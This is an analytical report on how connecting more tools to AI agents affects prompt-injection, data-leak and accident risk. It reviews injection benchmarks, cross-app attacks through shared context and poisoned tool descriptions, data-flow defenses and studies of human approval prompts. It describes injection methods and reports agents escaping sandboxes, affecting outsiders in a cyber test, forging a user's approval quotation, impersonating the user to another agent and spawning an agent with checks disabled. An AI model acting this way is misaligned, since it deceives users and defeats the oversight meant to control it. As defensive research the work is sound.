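The figures from Zhao and colleagues show that The Next Web is too broad in saying that connectors give agents all three properties by default. The claim is closer to the truth for an agent that can also open any web page, because the web supplies both untrusted text and a way to send data out. Such an agent needs only one connector with private data to have all three properties. Developers can limit how data gets out without removing web access. In one of Meta's examples, a travel assistant may open links from trusted sources but not addresses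 it has put together itself.

A similar objection concerns terminals. Zhao and colleagues found that a single command-running tool could fill all three roles, since a command can download a page, read a local file or upload one. Stein likewise argues that general-purpose tools, such as browser control and code execution, add the most to the range of actions an agent can take. An agent with a terminal and open network access can already do most things software can do, so a connector for a calendar or a project tracker adds few new kinds of action.

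The connector does add access to an account. In Stein's example, ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive only if the user enables a Drive tool, provides a login for the browser, or supplies access tokens for code to use. Without one of these, even an agent with a terminal can't open the user's private Drive files. The objection is therefore right about actions, but it doesn't show that the extra connector is harmless. Private data may be the one part of the trifecta that the agent lacked. For such an agent, it makes more sense to ask what is in the new account than how many tools the connector has.

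A third objection is that a possible flow may be very unlikely. Li and colleagues tested this without an attacker. They planted fake passwords and keys in files, databases and web pages, gave five models 147 office and coding tasks across eight harmless MCP servers, and searched the models' later actions for the planted text.

With GPT-5.4, the results ranged from no leaks in 39 runs to 29 in 39, depending on the path:

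| Path | Runs in which planted text crossed over |
|---|---|
| Web page to local file or database | 74% |
| Database to exported file | 28% |
| Settings file to script | 21% |
| File to written report | 3% |
| Secrets merely nearby during another task | 0% |

Some of these tasks asked for an exact copy, so the model could hardly leave the secrets out. Without those tasks, the web page path still leaked in 67% of runs. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because a page arrives as one block of text, which the model often doesn't filter, whereas a database query can return only the columns needed. In a comparison across models, the type of path accounted for about twice as much of the variation as the choice of model. Treating all 90 flows among ten connectors as equal would hide these differences. However, the tasks were artificial and didn't cover email or cloud storage.

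The number of flows that matter may also grow more slowly than n(n − 1). If only two of ten connectors can send anything to outsiders, there are 10 × 2 − 2 = 18 flows into those two. Each further connector that reads data but can't send it to outsiders adds two more, so the number grows linearly.

Whether an attack on a combination of tools succeeds also depends on the tools and the model. Of the ten toolchains that Zhao and colleagues tested with automatic approval, nine leaked data at least once in ten attempts. The exception combined a web scraper, a work planner and a music catalogue, which were so unrelated that the model never used them together as the attacker wanted. When the researchers tried a typical chain on seven models, every attempt failed against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

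This objection is stronger for accidents than for attacks. The rate of accidental leaks depends on the flows that people's tasks use most, so many unlikely flows may add very little. An attacker, however, can choose the path and needs only one good path among 90. Zhao and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know which servers the victim has connected, but the attacker can still write an instruction that suits a popular combination and put it where many agents will read it.

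### Four meanings of "more risk"

People who disagree about whether more connectors mean more risk may be talking about different quantities: the number of places where bad input can enter, the number of flows between services, the worst loss the agent could cause, or the number of chances for an accidental error. These grow at different rates, and a new connector can raise one without changing the others.

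**Places where bad input can enter** increase at most in proportion to the number of connectors. Only connectors that bring in other people's text count, and some of these are much more exposed than others. Anyone can write to a mailbox or post on a public website, while a private notebook contains mostly its owner's words until the owner pastes something in. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly says that agents which interact with public channels are more exposed to untrusted input. A user who adds three private file stores to a mailbox has four connectors but perhaps only slightly more exposure than before. Shared folders are more exposed than private ones because a colleague or client can add a document to them.

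**Flows** can grow with the square of the number of connectors, as explained above. This formula gives an upper limit on the paths between pairs of services. The limit falls if the user blocks some write tools, and much further if each session can use only a few connectors. Of the four, only flows have a formula that anyone can apply to a list of connected apps, which may be why it is easy to mistake the result for the risk itself.

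**The worst possible loss** rises in jumps as connectors are added. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the most consequential thing an agent can do before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. Adding an eleventh connector that only searches recipes doesn't change this maximum. Adding the first connector that can send money may raise it from an embarrassing email to an emptied account. Requiring the user to approve each payment before it completes keeps the maximum lower.

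OpenAI's guide separates this from the agent's reachable surface, which is all the data, systems, actions and destinations the agent can reach. The possible size of a data leak depends more on the reachable surface. If an attacker can get everything out through one exit, each added account adds its contents to the possible loss. Requiring approval before the agent sends data doesn't fully solve this, because the agent has already read the data and may be able to disclose it by another permitted route.

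A single connector can also endanger accounts that the user never linked. In Willison's example, an attacker sends an email telling the assistant to forward password-reset messages and then delete them. If this works, the attacker may be able to take over any of the user's accounts whose password can be reset by email. The worst loss from one mail connector can therefore be larger than that from ten other connectors combined.

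**The chance of an accidental mistake** grows mainly with the number of steps the agent takes, and a task that uses more services usually takes more steps. If an agent makes a harmful mistake in 1% of steps, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is about 5% in a five-step task and 18% in a twenty-step task. An unused connector adds no steps, but its tools give the model more wrong options to choose from.

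Some honest errors are possible only when an agent has a particular combination of permissions. In an example from OpenAI's guide, an agent that processes invoices notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it to keep working. The company allows payments to that vendor and payments of that size, so no single limit stops the agent, but nobody has authorised it to sign a new contract. An agent that could read invoices but not pay them would have had to tell someone about the subscription instead.

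The leaks that Li and colleagues measured were also errors of this kind. When a task called for output such as a summary or a script, and the secrets could have been left out, the five models included them in between 11.5% and 41.3% of runs. A short privacy reminder made little difference. Detailed instructions about what to remove cut GPT-5.4's rate from 13.9% to 0.3%, with the same tools connected and hardly any change in how often it completed its tasks. The same instructions helped two other models less.

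More connectors can even reduce accidental errors. Without a connector for a service, an agent may have to use the service's website or screen control. A connector adds to the agent's tools, but it can replace twenty uncertain clicks with a single call whose inputs the server can check.

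## Experiments on agents with many tools

Researchers test how easily an outsider can redirect an agent by building a simulated office with a mailbox, a file store and perhaps a bank account. They give the agent an ordinary task and plant an instruction in something it will read while doing that task. A test based on the invoice errand might add a line to the client's email telling the agent to send the budget sheet to an outside address. Because the accounts are simulated, a program can inspect them after the run and score whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it followed the planted instruction. Neither score means much alone, since an agent that refused to open any email would get a perfect security score but be useless.

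AgentDojo, which researchers at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs released in 2024, became the template for many later tests. It has 97 tasks in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel settings, and 629 test cases that each pair a task with an attack. The best models of the time completed fewer than two-thirds of the tasks even without an attack.

Tests like this become outdated quickly. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, meaning they score too close to the maximum for the tests to reveal much. OpenAI has since trained a model, also called GPT-Red, to attack its other models so that the company can fix the weaknesses it finds before wider release.

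### Where current models stand

The most detailed recent results by channel come from the system card (safety report) that Anthropic published with Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. These results are one version old, because Anthropic upgraded both models on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

The security firm Gray Swan ran one of the tests, using a benchmark it created with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and model developers. The benchmark has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. People wrote the attacks for public competitions, and the attacks had worked on several models. An attack counts as successful if the agent does something irreversible, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making a payment.

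For other tests, Anthropic used an adaptive attacker, an automated system that learns from its failures. The browser test used attacks first tried on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The table shows how Fable 5.1 did.

| Channel | Test | Without injection safeguards | With injection safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Gray Swan benchmark | 0.0% chance of success within 15 attempts | Not part of the test |
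| Screen control | Gray Swan benchmark | 4.1% chance of success within 15 attempts | Not part of the test |
| Screen control | Adaptive attacker, 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, in 2 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, in 2 scenarios |
| Browser | Attacks from Opus 4.7, 10 attempts in each of 110 scenarios | 2.64% of attempts, in 10 scenarios | None |
| Coding | Stronger adaptive attacker, 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios | 56.87% of attempts, in 38 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, in 36 scenarios |

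Of the settings tested, tool use is the most similar to an agent calling connectors, and it had the lowest attack success rate, 0.0%. Screen control was clearly more vulnerable on the same benchmark. For a user of Fable 5.1, letting the agent operate the screen may therefore add more risk than connecting another ordinary app. But the 0.0% applies to a fixed set of attacks that people had written for other models, and an attacker who studied Fable 5.1 might succeed more often.

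Every successful attack in the coding test came from responses by Opus 4.8, an older model. Fable 5.1 has a classifier that blocks dangerous cybersecurity requests and passes them to Opus 4.8, which handled about 64% of the requests in this test. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. A safeguard against people who misuse the model for hacking had therefore made the agent easier for outsiders to redirect. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

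The safeguards in the last column differ by row. For screen control and coding, they are probes that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. The browser test used Auto mode, which also checks the agent's next action. Claude Cowork always runs the probes, so the browser figure without safeguards doesn't reflect normal use of the product.

No attack got through Auto mode in 1,100 browser attempts. If the attempts were independent, that is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%. Nobody had adapted these attacks to Auto mode. The result applies less well to a user who has set a connector's tools to "Always allow", since that setting can skip the check on outgoing actions.

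Opus 5.5, released later in September, performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes gains in Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model meant for quick, repetitive work. That work may include sorting large numbers of emails from strangers, so resistance to prompt injection matters as much in Haiku as in a more expensive model.

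According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% against indirect injection, where the malicious text arrives in outside content, and 99.99% against direct injection. If each score is the share of attacks that failed, about 1 in 35 indirect attacks worked, compared with 1 in 10,000 direct attacks. Indirect injection is the type that matters for connectors. The 97.13% is not comparable with Anthropic's figures, which come from different attacks and scenarios.

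Gray Swan's benchmark compares companies' models more directly. Within 15 attempts, attackers had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1 overall and 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company. For most others, the success rate was between 24% and 53%. Claude ran with Anthropic's standard blocking classifiers, while Gray Swan tested other companies' models through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards. Anthropic also left out models that participants had attacked directly in the competitions, because the benchmark is harder for those models. These differences make the exact ranking uncertain, but they probably don't explain a gap this large.

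*FrontierBreach*, a newer benchmark from PromptArmor, uses longer office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor says *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark with a successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The company sells protection against such attacks, but its longer tasks address a weakness in many tests, because they give the agent more outside text to read and more chances to act on it.

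Vendors' own tests can also contain mistakes. Gray Swan found that some Claude 5 runs labelled "without thinking" in earlier system cards had used extended reasoning. In early 2026, VentureBeat raised a separate concern about Anthropic using Opus 4.6 to debug the infrastructure for evaluating that same model.

### One attempt and many attempts

The success rate usually reported for an attack is how often it works when the attacker tries once. An attacker who can send ten different emails is more likely to succeed, so researchers also report the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, where k might be 10, 15 or 100.

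In late 2025, Opus 4.5 followed a strong planted instruction 4.7% of the time on one attempt, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Within ten attempts the rate was 33.6%, and within 100 it was 63%. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rates would have been

1 − (1 − 0.047)¹⁰ ≈ 38% and 1 − (1 − 0.047)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

The first estimate is close to the measured rate, but the second is far too high, probably because some scenarios are more vulnerable than others. In some, an attack succeeds after a few attempts, while in others all 100 attempts fail, so a persistent attacker gains less than the simple formula predicts. This variation also means that an attack can nearly always work on one task even when the average success rate is low.

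Gray Swan's 2026 benchmark shows how much the newer models have improved:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

Opus 5 had a better result on the July version of the benchmark. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts. The September version added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Gray Swan had also changed how it ran the models. An attack success rate can therefore rise without any change in the model, because it also depends on the set of attacks.

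An attacker can also get many attempts by sending the same email to many people. Anthropic gives the example of a thousand inboxes, where the message can reach every agent that summarises them. At a success rate of 0.1%, a message sent to a million such agents would redirect about 1,000, so a risk that looks negligible to one user can still be worth exploiting on a large scale. This calculation is only an illustration, because the 0.1% averages many attacks and Anthropic's products have further safeguards.

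Repeatedly attacking one person is harder in practice than in these tests. The adaptive attacker trained on the same scenarios Anthropic used in the test, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know which connectors or instructions the victim's agent has. Each failed email also gives someone a chance to notice the attack. The figures for 200 attempts are therefore better for comparing safeguards than for predicting how many ChatGPT or Claude users will suffer an attack.

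### How one connected app can influence another

Most injection tests put the hostile text in an email, a file or a web page. In *Confused ChatGPT*, published in June 2026, Wang and colleagues tested whether one connected app could influence how ChatGPT used another. They built a secretly malicious app that found tourist attractions and a harmless one that searched for hotels, then connected both to their own accounts.

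In the first test, the user asked for viewpoints in Tokyo, and the malicious app returned a reasonable list. When the user later asked for hotels, ChatGPT searched in Osaka. In the second test, the malicious app got ChatGPT to call the hotel app even though the user hadn't asked for a hotel. Both attacks worked on all six models tested, from o3 to GPT-5.5 Thinking, although GPT-5.2 Thinking needed different wording.

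The cause was the conversation the two apps shared. Text from one app stays in the context when the model calls the next, without a reliable record of who wrote it. The hotel app had no flaw, and the two apps never communicated directly. Android and iOS, by contrast, run each app in its own protected space and control how apps pass data to each other.

The shared context also makes the product useful. A user can ask ChatGPT to find a flight and put it in a calendar because the model has the flight app's output in its context when it calls the calendar app. OpenAI can't hide every app's output from every other app without losing this ability. Wang and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI, but some undocumented options that made the attack stronger still worked when they published.

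Their experiment is good evidence that a second connection can create a risk that neither app has alone, but weaker evidence about how often this would happen. The researchers reported whether each attack worked, but not how many sessions it worked in, and they didn't test GPT-6. A real attacker would also have to get a malicious app through OpenAI's review and persuade people to connect it, or take over an app they already use. The hotel app had only a search tool, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models would have sent a payment just as readily.

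Some routes between apps did not work. The researchers found that a tool's description could influence GPT-5.5 Thinking, but instructions in the structured data a tool returned did not. They attribute the second result to the model's training. The finding about descriptions is more worrying because developers rewrote more than a thousand tool descriptions in the six weeks covered by PromptArmor's log.

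An idle connector can still affect an agent if its description stays in the context. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MCPXKIT*, catalogue 31 types of attack on MCP agents, including several in which one tool changes how the agent uses another. In one of these, the user never calls the malicious tool, but the agent reads its description when loading the list of tools, and this affects how the agent uses a legitimate tool.

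Guo and colleagues also found in 2025 that attacks involving files were more likely to succeed than attacks that ran malicious code, because the agents could often change files without asking the user. Models and approval settings have changed since then, but two attacks through the same shared context can have different results when the client treats the final action differently.

### Changing the number of tools

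To test directly whether more connections add risk, researchers would keep the model, the task and the planted instruction the same, and change only what else is connected. They could run the invoice errand with four, ten and forty connectors, and measure how often the attack worked, how often the agent chose the wrong tool, and how often it did accidental damage.

One AgentDojo experiment comes close to testing how the number of available tools affects attacks. The agent had to choose the tools it expected to need before reading any outside data, and it then lost access to the others for the rest of the task. With GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, this reduced the attack success rate from roughly 50% to under 8%. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as it did without the restriction.

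The filter worked because it usually removed the tool that the attacker needed. For the invoice errand, it would probably remove the email tool, so a planted instruction to email the budget sheet would fail. It wouldn't stop an instruction to post the figures in Slack, because the errand requires Slack. In 17% of AgentDojo's test cases, the tools needed for the task were also enough for the attack. The filter also works poorly when the agent can't plan in advance which tools it will need, as with a request to "do whatever the client's email asks".

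This result supports giving an agent fewer tools for each task, but it doesn't show that every extra connector adds the same risk. Removing 30 recipe and weather tools would have made little difference if the tool for sending email had stayed. Today's best models follow planted instructions much less often than GPT-4o did, so the same filter would prevent fewer successful attacks now.

The evidence on agents choosing the wrong tool has more to do with how many tool descriptions the model reads at once. In November 2025, Anthropic introduced a feature that lets Claude search a catalogue of tools and load only the few it needs, instead of reading every description at the start. In tests with large collections of MCP tools, the feature raised Opus 4's accuracy from 49% to 74% and Opus 4.5's from 79.5% to 88.1%, although the same tools were available with and without it.

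A long tool list can cause mistakes even without an attacker, particularly when tools have similar names. The problem also depends on the model and the product around it. The older model gained 25 percentage points from the search feature, while the newer one gained about 9. An agent with 40 connectors in a product that loads three at a time may choose the wrong tool less often than an agent with 15 in a product that loads them all.

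Neither experiment measured accidental harm. An accuracy score gives the same weight to choosing the wrong search tool, which wastes a few seconds, and choosing the wrong delete tool, which can lose a file. The experiments also didn't add connectors one at a time, so they can't show whether risk rises steadily, jumps when a particular connector is added, or levels off. The theory suggests a jump when an agent gains the last part of the lethal trifecta. Testing this would require comparing the effect of adding a harmless connector with that of adding one that supplies the missing part.

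### Errors without an attacker

Agents sometimes go beyond what the user allowed even when nobody has planted an instruction. Anthropic tests for this by giving a model a task in a sandbox it has deliberately weakened, then checking whether the model uses credentials or files from outside the sandbox. Kovacs reported in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (2026) that Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% and 39% for two earlier models, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.

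Anthropic designed the scenarios to make crossing the boundary possible, so these are not error rates for everyday work. The comparison between models is more informative. Mythos 5 went outside the sandbox more than twelve times as often as Mythos 5.2. Most users could not make that large a difference by disconnecting a few apps, and counting connectors would not reveal it.

The improvement may not fully carry over to real use, because newer models are better at recognising tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of transcripts from a separate set of Anthropic's audits, Mythos 5.2's internal activity linked this recognition to a choice it made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic says little about how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Opus 5.5 scored lower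 on awareness than Mythos 5.2, at 36%, but did almost as well in the weakened sandbox. Awareness is therefore less likely to explain the whole drop from 39%, though it still could.

Mythos 5 also affected real people and organisations during a test of its hacking skills. The UK AI Security Institute had asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and had left internet access on, which was its normal practice at the time. The model took actions beyond the test that affected outsiders in 9 of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic had turned off the cybersecurity safeguards that its public models have, so this rate is weak evidence of how Claude would behave in an office. But internet access mattered here, because without it the same decisions could not have affected anyone outside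 the test.

Anthropic also monitors how its own staff use its models, which gives a better idea of ordinary work. According to its September system card, Fable 5.1 got around a restriction to achieve some version of the user's goal in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions. In one case, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model made up a quotation from the user giving it. In another, the user told Fable 5.1 to "post" a code review. When a second agent refused to do this without direct orders from a person, Fable 5.1 started a new agent with a message written as if it came from the user. Auto mode blocked the command.

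In one of the rarest cases, Fable 5.1 was debugging some MCP tools when it tried to start another agent that could use every tool in a Google Calendar connector with permission checks turned off. Fable 5.1 was running in Auto mode, which blocked this too. If the client had let the new agent run, that agent would have had the same calendar access with fewer checks. Limits on one agent may therefore not be enough if it can start others.

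A rate below 0.01% is low, but at 0.01%, a company whose agents produced 100,000 completions a day would still see about ten such cases daily. Most would probably be minor. Anthropic's monitoring can miss some cases, and its staff are unusual users who code more and have more powerful internal tools than most ChatGPT or Claude subscribers.

Training can make this behaviour more likely. Anthropic found that some practice environments for Fable and Mythos 5.1 had accidentally rewarded guessing credentials, and that related cheating then appeared in environments the models had not trained on. It removed the faulty environments from later training. In one of thousands of trials during an external test, Fable 5.1 also found a way to read files beyond its sandbox. It didn't try to hide this or change anything, and Anthropic rated the incident low severity. Anthropic's explanation was that a model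 without clear boundaries will try whatever tools it has, in "expansive and sometimes surprising ways".

That is a reason to connect fewer accounts, since an agent can't make unexpected use of an account it doesn't have. It is also a reason to write clearer instructions and use better models. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Opus 5.5 is much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or outside its limits. Someone who upgrades to it and adds two connectors could have fewer accidents than before, although the worst possible accident may be larger.

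### Designs that restrict where data can go

Training and classifiers reduce the chance that a model will follow a planted instruction. Another approach is to assume that the model sometimes will, and to have ordinary software control which data can reach which tool. The best-known example is CaMeL, which researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025.

CaMeL divides the work between two models. The first receives the user's request but none of the outside data, and writes a short program that sets out the steps. For the invoice errand, the program would find the client's email, extract the amount, save the file, update the budget and post to Slack. The second model reads the email and returns the amount, but it can't call any tools. An instruction in the email such as "send the budget sheet to this address" therefore can't add a step to the program.

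The software that runs the program also tracks where each piece of data came from and who may receive it. Before each tool call, it checks this information against rules. A rule might allow the invoice amount to go to the team's Slack channel but not to an address that came from the email. This resembles capabilities, the remedy Hardy preferred for the confused deputy problem.

In AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with these guarantees, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without them. The drop is likely to be largest on tasks where the next step depends on what the agent reads. For example, if a user asks the agent to carry out a list of jobs in an email, the first model can't plan the jobs without seeing them, but letting the email set the plan would remove the protection.

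The guarantees also don't ensure that the agent's output is accurate. A dishonest client could put a false amount on the invoice, and CaMeL would copy it into the budget as the user asked. An attacker could also mislead the second model into writing a wrong summary, as long as nothing forbidden reached a tool. In addition, someone has to write the rules for each service. If the rules are too loose, private data can still leave, and if they are too strict, the agent keeps stopping to ask the user for permission.

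Whether CaMeL is worth a loss of 7 points depends on the model and the job. An agent that follows almost no planted instructions gains less from it than the models of 2024 would have. But the stronger attacker in Anthropic's coding tests still succeeded in 36 of 40 scenarios with probes running, so trained resistance and filters don't yet guarantee protection. Losing one task in twelve may be reasonable when an agent moves money or sends client files, but it probably isn't when the agent is finding a recipe.

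Wang and colleagues recommend similar changes for ChatGPT: separating each app's part of the context, recording where text came from, or giving each app limited capabilities. As a temporary measure, they suggest removing the undocumented options and labelling messages with the app that sent them. Labels alone would leave the model to decide what to follow, and it might still follow text labelled as coming from an app. Full separation would be stronger protection, but the flight app's answer has to reach the calendar, so OpenAI would have to decide which exchanges between apps to allow.

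## Do people catch harmful actions when asked to approve them?

An approval prompt gives the user a last chance to stop an agent that has followed a planted instruction or misread its task. Several of the safeguards described so far depend on human approval. Meta's Rule of Two, for example, relies on it when an agent has all three of the properties the rule lists. Approval protects users only to the extent that they can recognise a harmful request.

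### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest test of this. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the text of the prompt had changed.

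Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

If both had reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943 between them, only six more than Auto mode did alone.

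The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but Anthropic doesn't say that it randomized when the dangerous commands appeared, so the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives an earlier figure of 93%. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve by reflex. The number is weak evidence by itself, because most commands are safe and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automatic reviewer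 approves about 99% of the requests it receives. The experiment is more informative because every tester faced a command they should have refused.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People reject plans for many reasons besides danger, but they seem to pay more attention when asked about the direction of their work than about a single command.

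The 13.6% figure calls for caution for several reasons. Anthropic published it to justify a product change, in the same article that announced Auto mode as the default. The testers were hired and had none of their own files at stake, which may have made them careless, although knowing that someone was evaluating them could have had the opposite effect. The article also gives no false alarm rate for this test, which matters because a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%. Chance is a smaller problem, since the margin of error with 1,053 people is only about two percentage points.

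The test's main limit for connectors is that it covered only shell commands, so it doesn't show how often people would catch a harmful email or payment. Shell commands can be hard to read even for programmers, whereas most people can understand a request to email a stranger or pay an unfamiliar company. The same limit applies to the classifier's 89%, although Auto mode now also reviews emails, calendar changes and file edits in other Claude apps.

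### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval and Auto mode in real use. It examined Claude Code sessions from May to June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had opted in to sharing data. A model graded how severe any harm in each session was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the Auto mode sessions.

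Users chose the mode for these sessions rather than being assigned one at random, and some choose manual review because the work is dangerous. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts that Anthropic published the same day, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto describes leaving Auto mode when working on live infrastructure. If many users do the same, manually approved sessions will contain more serious accidents even if both kinds of review work equally well.

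Another problem is that both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so we can't tell which mode causes less harm overall without knowing how often each mode's sessions were flagged. Suppose, using made-up rates, that the safety systems flagged 1 in 1,000 manual sessions and 3 in 1,000 Auto mode sessions. Out of 100,000 sessions of each kind, about 6 manual sessions (6.3% of 100) and 7 Auto mode sessions (2.4% of 300) would contain serious harm. The real rates could just as easily favour Auto mode. Among flagged sessions, serious harm was not more common in Auto mode, which fits the experiment.

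Users also often let agents act without manual review, so the realistic alternative to an automatic check is often no check. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. For most of these users, the rule was broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off.

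*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found the same habit in a collection of 290 reports about agents and files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt told the user too little, for instance by showing a short command that would run a script without showing what the script did. (Some reports involved both.)

### Emails, files and payments

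Two smaller experiments from 2026 used actions closer to those of a consumer connector. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests involving email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing. Each person made 12 decisions, and half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set.

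Each participant saw one of four kinds of approval prompt, with 20 people assigned to each kind. The first, an ordinary prompt, gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact inputs to the tool. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but rearranged them to state the combined effect of the steps.

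| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| With exact inputs | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| With instructions and log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| With the combined effect stated | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Better prompts seem to help a good deal, though people spent about twice as long on them. Most of the improvement came from adding information. Rearranging it helped by an estimated 8 points or so, but the true effect could be anywhere from a 20-point improvement to a slight worsening. The participants were unpaid, and the researchers didn't register their analysis in advance.

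In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 Americans who didn't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and payments. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

One group had to approve every action, and it approved 40% of the unrequested ones. This figure somewhat overstates the failures, because 88% of the group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people might welcome. Excluding that call, the group approved 32% of unrequested actions. Between 32% and 35% approved the lounge pass, travel insurance, permanently deleting an old timesheet, and reading bank transactions or private messages. Only 21% let the agent post publicly that the user was travelling.

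For a second group, a model reviewed the actions first and asked users to approve only the ones it didn't clear. It flagged all seven unrequested actions, but participants still approved them 46% of the time.

A third group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. These rules resemble the settings for individual tools in Claude, and this group was the least protected. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions that those rules required them to review.

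That 67% is partly due to selection, because the most cautious people had chosen "never" and didn't see those prompts. But even counting everything the rules blocked, 60% of the unrequested actions went ahead. Yan's explanation is that "ask" looks like a cautious middle option but leaves the decision open. Participants felt equally in control in all three groups, so their sense of control didn't reflect how well the settings protected them.

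These approval rates look much better than the 86% in Anthropic's study, but the studies differ in how often a bad request appeared. Anthropic's testers saw one in a whole session, while bad requests made up half of those shown to Hossain's volunteers and more than a third of those shown to Yan's participants. Someone who has just seen two suspicious requests will probably read the third more carefully. Bad requests are rare in ordinary use, so people may catch a smaller share of them than Hossain's and Yan's participants did.

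People can also do better when they watch the whole task. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants supervised an agent on websites designed to manipulate visitors, for example through hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, they were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising. But supervising took more mental effort and narrowed their attention, so they noticed fewer of the tricks. Constant supervision would also be hard to keep up for an agent that works for hours or runs on a schedule.

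### How more connectors make approval harder

A connector produces approval prompts only when the agent uses it. But people link connectors to have the agent do tasks they used to do by hand, and each of those tasks may need approval. If every change needs the user's approval, the invoice errand produces three prompts, and ten such errands would produce 30.

Carefully reviewing 18 requests a day takes longer than people seem willing to spend. Decisions took 33 seconds each with Hossain's fullest prompt, and at that rate the 18 actions in Yan's simulated day would take about ten minutes. Yan's participants who had to approve every action spent an average of 2 minutes 22 seconds on all 18, or about eight seconds each. Anthropic's testers caught only one dangerous command in twenty after 50 prompts, a number that a user who sees 18 a day would pass on the third day. However, Anthropic measured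 that decline within a single session, and a night's rest may undo some of it.

Each new service also adds to what the user must know to judge requests. For a request to share a Google Drive file, they need to know who can open a shared link. For a request to merge a change on GitHub, they need to know whether the change goes live at once. Yan argues that the main difficulty is understanding what the requests mean, rather than how many there are, because the technical names of tools don't express consequences such as spending money or publishing something. Someone who handles email confidently may have little idea what an action in a customer database would do.

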